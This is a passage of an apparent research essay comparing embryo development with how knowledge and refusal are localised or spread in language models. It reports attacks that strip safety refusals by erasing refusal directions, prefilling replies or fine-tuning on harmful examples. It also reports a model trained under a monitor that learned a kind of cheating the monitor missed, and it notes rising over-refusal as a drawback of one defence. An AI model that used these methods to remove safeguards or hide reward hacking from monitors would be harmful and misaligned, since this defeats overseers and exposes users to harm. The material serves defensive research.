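To test how thoroughly the biology knowledge had been removed, Shilov and colleagues trained all the model's weights again on a mixture that was half biology. They counted the steps it took to predict biology as well as a model that had learned it normally. For comparison, they ran the same test on two models trained on filtered data and one treated with RMU, an unlearning method that corrupts a finished model's representations of the target topic.

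| How the researchers removed biology | Steps to relearn it | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The filtered models serve as the control for the savings score because they never trained on the biology articles. The RMU model needed only 50 steps to relearn the material, while the model with the stricter filter needed 350. That is a saving of 86%, so much of what the RMU model had learned probably survived. The model with masked gradients showed no savings, though part of its slowness may come from being a slightly worse model overall. Compared with filtered models of equal general ability, it matched the weaker filter in the later part of its relearning. Even by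 that comparison, gradient masking removed the knowledge far more thoroughly than RMU did.

This deliberately produces something close to mosaic development. The researchers choose where the ability will be located before training starts, much as an ascidian mother places Macho-1 messenger RNA in one part of the egg, and the other components don't make up for the ability's loss. But training on enough biology text restores it.

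### Text that nobody labelled

Labels on real training data are incomplete, and unlabelled text on the target topic can change any weight. Cloud and colleagues found that the ordinary weights learned less about the topic from this text than expected, and proposed an explanation called absorption. Once the reserved weights have learned something from labelled text, they also help to predict similar unlabelled text. This leaves less error to correct, so the ordinary weights learn less from that text. Kleinman and colleagues' two-pathway network behaved similarly when one pathway had a head start.

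In one demonstration, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream, but related words, including "Oregon" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that dimension.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much escapes absorption, which they call leakage:

leakage = equivalent tokens / unlabelled target tokens

Equivalent tokens are the amount of target text an ordinary model would need to be trained on to predict the topic equally well. In a model with 64 million parameters trained on English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller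 models leaked more. For a filtered model, leakage is 100% by definition, because it learns from unlabelled text in the ordinary way.

The evidence for absorption as the cause is mixed. Unlabelled Spanish produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than English did, as expected if absorption were the cause. But its gradients in the ordinary weights were only slightly smaller than those from English, which is hard to reconcile with so little leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients may matter as well as their size.

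Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to models of up to 5 billion parameters. They gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp a removable module each. With complete labels, removing modules worked about as well as filtering at every size. When only half the text was labelled, an 800-million-parameter model without its modules predicted the removed topics as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a filtered model. Small adapters trained separately for each topic matched the modules when labels were complete, so gradient routing isn't the only way to build in locality. The relearning test used only about half a million tokens per topic, and Roland and colleagues expect that more tokens would partly restore the removed capabilities.

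### Routing a tendency instead of a topic

The same idea can work for a model's tendencies. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that it had to solve in code, with a monitor that could detect only one kind of cheating. When they penalised the cheating the monitor caught, the model learned a different kind and used it in about 26% of its attempts.

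They then left the reward unchanged and applied the updates from flagged attempts to a removable adapter. The model cheated in up to 38% of attempts with the adapter in place. Removing it reduced cheating of every kind almost to zero, and the model then solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

Absorption may have had little to do with this. The model already had an easy way to cheat, so it had little to gain from learning one that the monitor would miss, and the other kinds of cheating never became common. Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for absorption as weak. They also note that useful skills can end up in the adapter and be lost when it is removed.

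### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

A removable module would be a poor design for refusal, because anyone with access to the weights could delete it. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, aim for the opposite. In engineering, a system fails closed if a partial fault makes it deny access. They argue that most language models fail open, since removing one direction is enough to stop most refusals. Their training method repeats four steps:

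1. Find a direction that the current model depends on to refuse.
2. Add it to a list, and suppress every direction on the list, at all layers, while the model reads harmful prompts.
3. Train the model to refuse those prompts anyway. With nothing suppressed, also train it to answer harmless prompts as the original model did.
4. Return to the first step with the changed model.

The suppression extends the formula for erasing one direction:

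*x*′ = *x* − *QQ*<sup>T</sup>*x*

Here *x* is the residual stream, and the columns of *Q* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span everything on the list. Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds, so the last round suppressed ten of the stream's thousands of dimensions. They used 5,000 harmful prompts, paired with the original model's refusals, and 4,700 harmless ones. The finished model was the version with the lowest attack success on a separate set of 50 harmful prompts.

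Keeping the whole list suppressed made a large difference. In one comparison, the researchers suppressed only the newest direction in each round, so the model could still rely on older ones. When they later erased all ten directions from that version of Llama 3, attack success rose from 0% to 97%, whereas with the full method it rose to only 1%.

Each round also resembles an experiment on regulation. The refusal direction stays suppressed throughout the training, so any refusal that returns must depend on something else. Such a return is some of the evidence for rebuilding that the fine-tuning experiments lacked. However, the model had thousands of examples to copy, and Driesch's cells had none.

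The table compares each model before and after this training. The jailbreak column averages results across six methods of rewording or disguising harmful prompts. The last column shows how often the model answered harmless prompts that look dangerous.

| Model | Attack success with jailbreaks | Attack success with refusal direction erased | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 66.5% → 1.5% | 72% → 46% |
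| Llama 3, 8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 92.0% → 0.0% | 98% → 92% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 91.0% → 0.0% | 98% → 88% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 60.0% → 0.0% | 100% → 76% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | Not tested | 94% → 96% |

The gain in robustness is large, and accuracy on six general tests fell by less than one percentage point in every model. The main drawback is unnecessary refusal, which rose sharply in Llama 2 and the larger Gemma. It could be more common than the last column shows, because the test used only 50 harmless prompts, and they came from the same collection as 200 of the training prompts.

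The training probably didn't produce ten independent mechanisms. When Coalson and Hong added each of Llama 3's ten directions to the model's activations on harmless prompts, only three reduced compliance below 10%. The last five directions were hardly active on harmful prompts. The experiments don't show whether the remaining mechanisms respond when one is lost, as in the self-repair that arises without such training, or are just spare capacity.

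### Varying the words of a refusal

Varying how refusals begin in the training data is a simpler change that may also spread refusal out. According to Labunets, examples that all teach the model to begin with "I" push its activations in roughly the same direction, while examples with different first words push them in different directions.

Labunets measures this spread with the stable rank, a rough count of how many directions matter in a set of activations. For a list of first words, it has a simple form:

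stable rank = 1 / (share of the most common first word)

If all 40 refusals in a dataset start with "I", the stable rank is 1. If four different words each start ten of the refusals, it is 4. The model's activations may not follow the same pattern, so Labunets tested whether they do.

Labunets fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose released checkpoints he had also compared, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Every model was trained on the same questions, but the refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words, depending on the model. Labunets compared the models at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings gave the refusal activations a higher stable rank, and erasing the single refusal direction reduced refusal by less.

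This supports a causal link between wording and vulnerability, because only the refusals differed. But the model was small and could already refuse, and Labunets did not test removing several directions at once. With varied openings, an attacker might just have to remove more directions. Labunets doubts that varied wording would be a complete defence.

Pretraining choices may matter too. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) removed the refusal direction from models pretrained on different safety data. A model whose pretraining data included rewritten harmful text and warning tags kept most of its refusal, while one pretrained only on text rated safe lost much more.

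### What to localise and what to spread

It makes sense to localise knowledge that a developer may want to remove, such as dangerous knowledge, because it would be hard to delete if it were spread over many independent components. Protective behaviour such as refusal should survive damage, so it makes sense to build it in redundantly rather than confine it to one module, where it would be easy to delete.

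The division is less clear in practice because dangerous knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge. Much of what a model needs to know to help with vaccines also bears on biological weapons, and Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may sometimes be impossible. Removing information also doesn't stop a user from supplying it in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to share this weakness with filtering.

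The two aims could also conflict. Recognising a request that involves a danger requires some knowledge of that danger, so removing the knowledge might weaken refusal on the same subject. The experiments on removing knowledge can't settle this, because they measured how well models predict text, not whether they refuse requests. Roland and colleagues also leave open whether later instruction training would preserve the separation between modules.

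### Whether redundancy helps against other damage

A model trained to withstand the loss of one direction may still be vulnerable to the loss of another. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) introduced DeepRefusal, a method that trains models under ablation and predates *Fail-Closed Alignment*. DeepRefusal erases a single fixed refusal direction at random points during training. Erasing it too rarely gives little protection, and erasing it too often makes the model refuse harmless requests.

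When Coalson and Hong tested DeepRefusal on Llama 3, attacks succeeded 16% of the time if they erased a refusal direction calculated from average activations, and 37.5% if they erased one found by optimisation. Their own method reduced these figures to 0% and 17%. These results fit what Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *INSEP*, that training under ablation ties a defence to the particular direction used in training. They propose making harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart along that direction, while training the model to keep refusing. Their method had the best overall score of seven defences tested on eight models, but the comparison didn't include fail-closed training.

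The redundancy from fail-closed training also helps against some quite different kinds of damage. Coalson and Hong ablated neurons chosen by the method of Wei and colleagues. In three of four original models, attack success reached at least 85% while general accuracy fell by less than 8%. After fail-closed training, attack success passed 85% only when accuracy had fallen by about 19%. The training had made safety and general ability harder to separate, even though it never involved ablating neurons.

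It carried over less reliably to prefilling, in which an attacker writes the first words of a compliant reply and the model continues it. Average attack success fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate was 5.5% or less in both Gemma models and Qwen, but stayed above 83% in Llama 3. Llama 3 had been the most robust of the five models against jailbreaks, so robustness to one kind of attack did not reliably predict robustness to another.

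Fine-tuning is the more important test, because it can change every component at once. Coalson and Hong did not try it, and neither did Brugere and colleagues, who treat it as a separate threat. The nearest evidence comes from *HARC* (2026), which describes a defence built on directions for harm and refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples removed its protection, much as with ordinary safety training. A defence that altered more of the residual stream lasted for about 400. *HARC* suggests that the first defence failed sooner because it changed only a few dimensions, which left an attacker less to undo. If that is right, spreading refusal across more dimensions should help somewhat, but 400 examples is still very few.

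Protection against fine-tuning doesn't reliably extend to removal of the refusal direction either. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that removing this direction could defeat two defences designed to withstand fine-tuning.

Varied wording is the most promising exception. It weakened the effect of erasing a direction in Labunets's experiment and slowed the loss of safety during fine-tuning in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. The two experiments used different models and training data, so it isn't clear that one mechanism explains both results. A direct test would train one model on repetitive refusals and another on varied ones, match how often they refuse, and then erase a direction in one copy of each and fine-tune another copy.

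## Where cells and network components differ

The need for example refusals to copy is only one of several points where an argument from embryos to networks can break down. A researcher can report that refusal returned without mentioning embryos at all. But anyone who expects the words "mosaic" and "regulative" to explain or predict what a network does needs premises like these:

- Each part contains a description of the whole.
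- The system repairs itself.
- The parts have boundaries that don't depend on the experimenter.
- The parts descend from one another by division.
- There is a normal form to which the system can return.

All five are roughly true of early embryos. For an ordinary language model, each is false or needs a good deal of qualification.

### No component describes the network

Nearly every cell in an early embryo carries a complete genome, so an isolated blastomere has the genes for organs it would not have formed in the intact embryo. A neuron in a language model has only the weights on its inputs and outputs, and an attention head has only a few weight matrices, so neither contains enough information to rebuild the rest of the network.

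A complete genome is not enough for regulation, however. Driesch found that some parts of a sea urchin embryo could form a whole animal even at the 800-cell stage, but an ascidian cell, which also has a full genome, makes only half a larva when isolated at the two-cell stage. Weber points out that having a copy of the genome in every cell doesn't answer Driesch, because biologists still have to explain why cells in different positions use different genes at different times. Some kinds of compensation also don't require the equivalent of a complete genome, since a backup head only has to do more of what it already does.

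One could also keep the premise by treating a different unit as the cell. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so the positions are more like cells and the shared weights more like a genome. Wang and colleagues similarly treated token sequences, rather than heads or neurons, as the cells.

But this choice changes how to interpret the refusal experiments. Pruning a neuron or ablating a head throughout a run removes it at every position. If the weights are the genome, these experiments resemble disabling a gene in every cell more than killing one blastomere. The closest match for killing a blastomere would be to erase the residual stream at a single position and see whether the other positions compensate.

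### Where the repair comes from

Driesch's separated cells became larvae in plain sea water through their own growth and signalling. Lasting repair in a network needs training data and an optimiser (the program that calculates how to change the weights), both of which are outside the network. A network can repair itself within a run without an optimiser, but that repair doesn't last.

Training restores refusal when the data contain refusals and removes it when they contain compliance. This weakens the case for treating the network, optimiser and data as one system that repairs itself much as an embryo does. Surroundings can redirect an embryonic cell too, as the micromeres did when they turned animal cells into gut, but the cell's own genes limit what it can become.

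*Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025) describes a possible exception, an unusual network that keeps a slowly changing record of which connections have mattered. After the researchers removed 75% of its blocks of connections at random, the network regrew connections with no retraining signal, but its error settled at 4.7 times the level before the damage. In a separate test, it relearned a forgotten task only 1.04 times as fast as a new network learned it. This is one little-known result, but it suggests that other designs might not need the outside optimiser that ordinary networks do.

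### What counts as a part

A blastomere has a membrane, so Berrill didn't have to decide where one ascidian cell ended and the next began when he separated them by pouring water from one vessel to another. A researcher who studies refusal has to choose among weights, neurons, heads, layers, directions and features, and the answer can depend on that choice.

Suppose the refusal signal lies along a direction that uses all 4,096 numbers of the residual stream equally. If *r* is that direction, scaled to length 1, and *c* is the strength of the signal, then

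*x* = *c r*, and each of the 4,096 numbers supplies *c*/4,096 of the total *r* · *x* = *c*

Erasing the direction removes the whole signal, while setting one of the numbers to zero removes about 0.02% of it. Two researchers studying the same network could therefore both be right if one reported that refusal depends on a single component and the other that it is spread over thousands.

Embryologists also had to choose how to divide an embryo. Hörstadius got different results from the sea urchin when he cut it into layers instead of lengthwise halves, and neither cut was the correct one. Some network components are also more natural units than others. A neuron applies its own nonlinear function to its input, and an attention head has its own weights, while a direction in the residual stream can point anywhere. But embryologists who disagreed about a cell's fate still agreed on what a cell was.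 A claim that refusal is local in a network is incomplete until the researcher specifies the kind of component.

### Parts that do not divide

During cleavage, the fertilised egg divides repeatedly without growing (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Developmental Biology*, 2015). Each cell therefore inherits a share of the egg's contents, which is how Macho-1 reaches the future muscle cells. A transformer normally has the same heads and neurons at the end of training as at the start, and one training step can change all of them. No head descends from another, so Roux's idea that cleavage distributes determinants has no counterpart in a transformer. The mosaic score that Song and Villoutreix used for the worm requires a family tree, so nobody could calculate it for a transformer.

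Network components can specialise without dividing. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), two attention heads attended to overlapping ranges of numbers early in training, and later each handled a separate range. The spacing of the numbers in the training lists strongly influenced which form of specialisation appeared. This is reasonably similar to cells taking on different fates in response to their surroundings, but it does not show what either head would do if a researcher removed the other.

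Some researchers grow networks from a single cell. In *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs* (2023), a second network runs inside every neuron and determines whether that neuron replicates, using information from connected neurons. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) shows one cell growing into a controller with 7 neurons and 13 connections within 200 steps.

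Hampton and Adami, in *Evolution of Robust Developmental Neural Networks*, damaged a network of this kind. Every cell in their simulated tissue carried the same artificial genome, and the mature tissue computed a simple logical function of two inputs. They removed half of the tissue, including the founding cell whose signal normally supports growth. After 80 steps, the tissue had regrown with a different arrangement of cells and computed the same function. Nobody had designed or selected it for self-repair. The organism was tiny and hand-written, but it shows that an artificial neural network can have a genome, lineages and regulation. Ordinary language models have no genome or lineages because of how developers build them.

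### Time, depth and exact copies

Ablation in a network is reversible, so researchers can ablate one head, restore it, ablate another and compare the results on the same prompt. Embryologists cannot return a blastomere to an embryo and start again from the same state. They also had to handle many eggs because eggs vary naturally, whereas exact copies of a network do not.

A thousand ablations in copies of Llama 2 provide evidence about only one model. Driesch's surviving cells came from many different embryos, so his result could be evidence about the species. Chang and colleagues' separately pretrained models failed on noticeably different prompts, even when they had the same pretraining data and safety examples. A general claim about refusal therefore needs several training runs, which are far more expensive than copies.

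"Early" also has a different meaning for cells than for layers. An early embryonic cell exists before its descendants, whereas all of a transformer's layers exist from the start of training, and an early layer comes first only in the order of computation. Damage to an early layer can affect every later one, which is a fair parallel to the loss of a signalling cell, but it is not evidence of what formed first during training.

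Even training time doesn't correspond neatly to developmental time. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that training may compress evolution, development and learning from experience into one process, and calls the analogy only conceptual. *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads* (2026) likewise does not match the training of transformers to any single developmental process. If pretraining is more like evolution than like an embryo's first hours, then a model's ability to recognise harm early in training is more like an inherited trait than a cell's early commitment to a fate.

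### An artificial system that regrows

A neural cellular automaton resembles an embryo much more closely than a language model does. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a model of how bodies take shape. It is a grid of cells that grows from one living cell into a picture, such as a lizard. Every cell runs the same small neural network, and no central program gives the cells their positions.

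Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026), in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, describe the algorithm in detail. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Four give its colour and opacity, and the other 12 are hidden numbers that training can use for memory and signalling. At each step, the cell takes its own 16 numbers and estimates how each of them changes across and down the surrounding three-by-three block. These 48 values go into the small network, which has about 8,000 weights and produces a change for each of the cell's numbers:

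*s*<sub>i</sub>(*t* + 1) = *s*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) + *m*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) *f*(*n*<sub>i</sub>(*t*))

Here *s*<sub>i</sub> is the state of cell *i*, *n*<sub>i</sub> is the list of 48 values, and *f* is the network that all cells share. The factor *m*<sub>i</sub> is randomly 1 or 0 at each step, so some cells skip the update and the pattern can't depend on cells updating in sync. If neither a cell nor any of its neighbours has an opacity above 0.1, the cell counts as dead and its numbers become zero.

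To train the network, the researchers start with a single living cell, run the rule for 64 to 96 steps and compare the visible result with the target picture. They then propagate the error back through all the steps to adjust the shared weights. The weights stay fixed after training, so any later repair comes from the cells' interactions.

The formula resembles the one for a transformer layer because both add a change to the current state. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with different weights. If a researcher damages layer 20 of 32, only 12 layers remain to repair the loss during that forward pass. An automaton can apply the same rule for as long as the experimenter lets it run. In Masumori and colleagues' experiments, the hidden state took hundreds of steps to return after an injury.

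### Practice at being damaged

Mordvintsev and colleagues compared three kinds of training. In the first and simplest, the automaton only had to grow a picture from one cell. Some of the patterns later exploded or decayed, while others were almost stable or could even regrow missing parts. In the second, the automaton also had to maintain the picture, and it often gained some ability to regenerate without being directly trained to. In the third, the researchers damaged patterns during training, and regeneration became much stronger.

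This ability comes from training on a pool of earlier results. Masumori and colleagues kept 1,024 grids in the pool and drew eight at a time. They erased circular patches from some of the eight, reset the one with the largest error to a single living cell, and trained the rule to produce the lizard from all of them. The training therefore covered growth, maintenance and repair together.

How well a neural cellular automaton repairs damage without being trained to do so depends on the pattern. According to Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of 'Game of Life'* (2025), Mordvintsev first noticed regeneration when two simulated butterflies collided and one regrew a withered wing, which he had not trained it to do. In *Growing 3D Artefacts and Functional Machines with Neural Cellular Automata* (2021), a tree made of blocks regrew after it was cut in half, though its training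 had included no damage. A caterpillar-shaped machine regrew only 30% of its lost structure under the same conditions.

*Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) finds that a neural cellular automaton trained on a single texture can repair it without special training. An automaton trained on several tends to fill damaged areas with the wrong textures unless the researchers also damage its patterns during training.

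Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *A New Kind of Network*, measured regeneration with the same recovery fraction used above for refusal, written as a percentage. With a training pool, one automaton recovered 58.7% of the loss caused by damage. Without the pool, the figure was −196.2%, meaning the picture deteriorated further, by nearly twice the original loss. But the pool supplied both half-grown and damaged pictures, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

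Their results also show that a higher recovery fraction does not always mean a better final result. An automaton with fixed filters for sensing its neighbours recovered 84.9%, compared with 58.7% for one that learned its filters. Yet the automaton with learned filters ended up with the better picture, with an error of 0.128 compared with 0.144. Its picture had also been much better at the start, so it had more to lose. Similarly, a model with weak refusal could recover a large share of a small loss and still be less safe than a model that recovered a smaller share.

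Two ordinary image networks in the same study scored 100% for recovery after damage, although each produces its image in a single pass. A perfect recovery score therefore doesn't prove that anything has regrown.

### Damage to cells and damage to the rule

In most of these tests, the researchers erased the cells' states and left the shared rule intact. The surviving cells still had all the weights needed to grow the missing part, just as Driesch's cells still had complete genomes. Pruning a language model removes some of its weights, so the automata's regrowth is little reason to expect a pruned model to recover.

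The closest automaton test to pruning is in *MetaLearnNCA* (2026), which describes an automaton that stores what it has learned about a new classification task in a grid of 28 by 28 cells. The researchers replaced circular patches of this stored program, each covering about 6.4% of the grid, with noise. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 93.4% after one patch and to 81.8% after two, then towards chance as the damage grew. The system tolerated a small loss, but spare capacity could explain this, and the results don't show that the program repaired itself.

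Masumori and colleagues tested how much of an automaton takes part in a repair. They erased a patch with a radius of five cells, then blocked small updates, but not large ones, beyond a chosen distance from the patch's centre. Recovery was significantly worse until the unrestricted zone had a radius of 14 cells and contained about 74% of all living cells. So repairing even a small patch required small updates across most of the automaton. The test resembles the self-repair experiments in which researchers held backup heads at their normal outputs, and its result suggests that looking only at the components nearest the damage could miss some of the compensation.

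Practice also affects language models. Fail-closed training exposes a model to damage, so its good performance after damage is partly a result of that training. It would be a mistake to treat this performance as a natural property of neural networks, or to expect it after a kind of damage that the training didn't include.

Automata sometimes do generalise to new damage. In *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025), simulated bricks learned to signal the direction of missing neighbours in damaged shapes. The researchers then started from a small cluster of bricks, a condition absent from training, and used an outside procedure to add new bricks wherever the existing ones signalled damage. This rebuilt almost all the shapes.

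### Which whole comes back

An automaton has a target picture, so a researcher can measure exactly how much its current state differs from that picture. Refusal has no single target, because many different replies can refuse the same request and a model could return to at least two earlier states, one from pretraining and one from safety training.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, developmental biologists mostly explain structure and often set function aside. Studies of refusal score a model's replies, so they mostly assess function rather than structure. Hampton and Adami's regrown tissue would pass a test of function but not one of structure, and Lo and colleagues' retrained DistilBERT is a similar case.

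A model's behaviour can change even when its refusal rate fully recovers. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts, loses its refusal and then refuses 90 again. Its recovery fraction is 1, but the ten prompts it now answers could all be different from the original ten. It would then behave differently on 20 prompts, and a developer who had blocked the original ten by other means would be unprotected against the new ones.

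*Visualising the Attractor Landscape of Neural Cellular Automata* (Stovold, Kvalsund and colleagues, 2026) describes an automaton that recovered from damage by growing a complete but incorrect pattern. The automaton grew a gecko that switched between green and blue when it received a signal. When the researchers erased the middle of a blue gecko, it healed into an intact green one without receiving the signal, so a test of shape alone would have recorded a complete recovery. The damage had moved the automaton into a state from which its rule led to green.

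Embryos don't restore an exact original either. Driesch's larvae had too few cells, and often an off-centre gut. The form an animal restores also isn't always fixed by its genes. *Open Ended Dreamer* (Glanois, Sudhakaran and colleagues, 2023) describes flatworms that researchers had altered to have two heads. When these worms were cut up in plain water, they regenerated with two heads again, without further treatment.

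Networks may also have something like a normal form, given the similar layouts that Wang and colleagues found, but nobody has shown such a regularity for refusal. The computer scientist Ken Stanley says in the Quanta article that an automaton is trained towards a target picture, whereas evolution never had an ideal fish to aim for. Without a known normal form for refusal, a researcher can still define recovery by naming a reference state in advance, such as the same model before damage on a fixed list of prompts, and comparing replies one by one. This makes "recovered" precise, but only by a standard the researcher has chosen.

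### What the comparison can still do

Despite these differences, embryology can suggest better experiments. Its history is useful mainly because it shows how researchers misread good data, and most of their mistakes have a counterpart in research on refusal.

| Lesson from embryos | Control for a network |
|---|---|
| The sea urchin regulated after a lengthwise cut but much less after a crosswise one | Repeat the test with neurons, heads and directions before calling refusal local or spread out |
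| A dead frog cell held back its neighbour | Compare zeroing a component, replacing it with its average and pruning it |
| Animal cells became gut beside micromeres | Test the damaged model with different system prompts and different later training |
| Ascidian half larvae looked whole | Compare individual replies, then ablate the original components again |
| Worm cells have the same neighbours in every animal | Change a component's surroundings before calling its role fixed |

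These controls can change the interpretation of a result. Suppose refusal falls by 60 percentage points when a researcher sets a head's output to zero, but by only 5 when she replaces it with the head's average output on harmless prompts. The larger fall is then probably due mostly to the abnormal signal created by zeroing. If both replacements cause the same fall, the head itself is more likely to matter. If refusal then returns under a system prompt with safety guidelines, the model has another route to refusing, but only in some contexts.

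The last lesson in the table is that a cell's normal fate need not be a determined one. A neuron that responds to every harmful prompt, in every copy and every repeated search, has a regular role in the intact model. We can't tell from that regularity whether the neuron would keep the role if training changed its inputs, or whether other neurons would take over if it disappeared. The repeatability of Liu and colleagues' search is strong evidence for where the stock refusal is in Qwen3-4B, but it doesn't show that the refusal has to stay there.

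The effect of further training can't be predicted from an ablation, because self-repair and relearning work differently. If refusal returns quickly, that doesn't necessarily mean the network has rebuilt anything. One result also isn't enough to classify a whole model as mosaic or regulative, since the same model may lose its stock refusals and keep its warnings.

The comparison also can't be used to judge whether regulation would be desirable. A model that restored lost behaviour could restore refusal after an attack, but it could equally restore a dangerous tendency that its developers had tried to remove. Finally, facts about embryos are not evidence about networks. Knowing that sea urchins regulate and ascidians mostly don't may help a researcher think of a test, but it doesn't make either result more likely in a language model.
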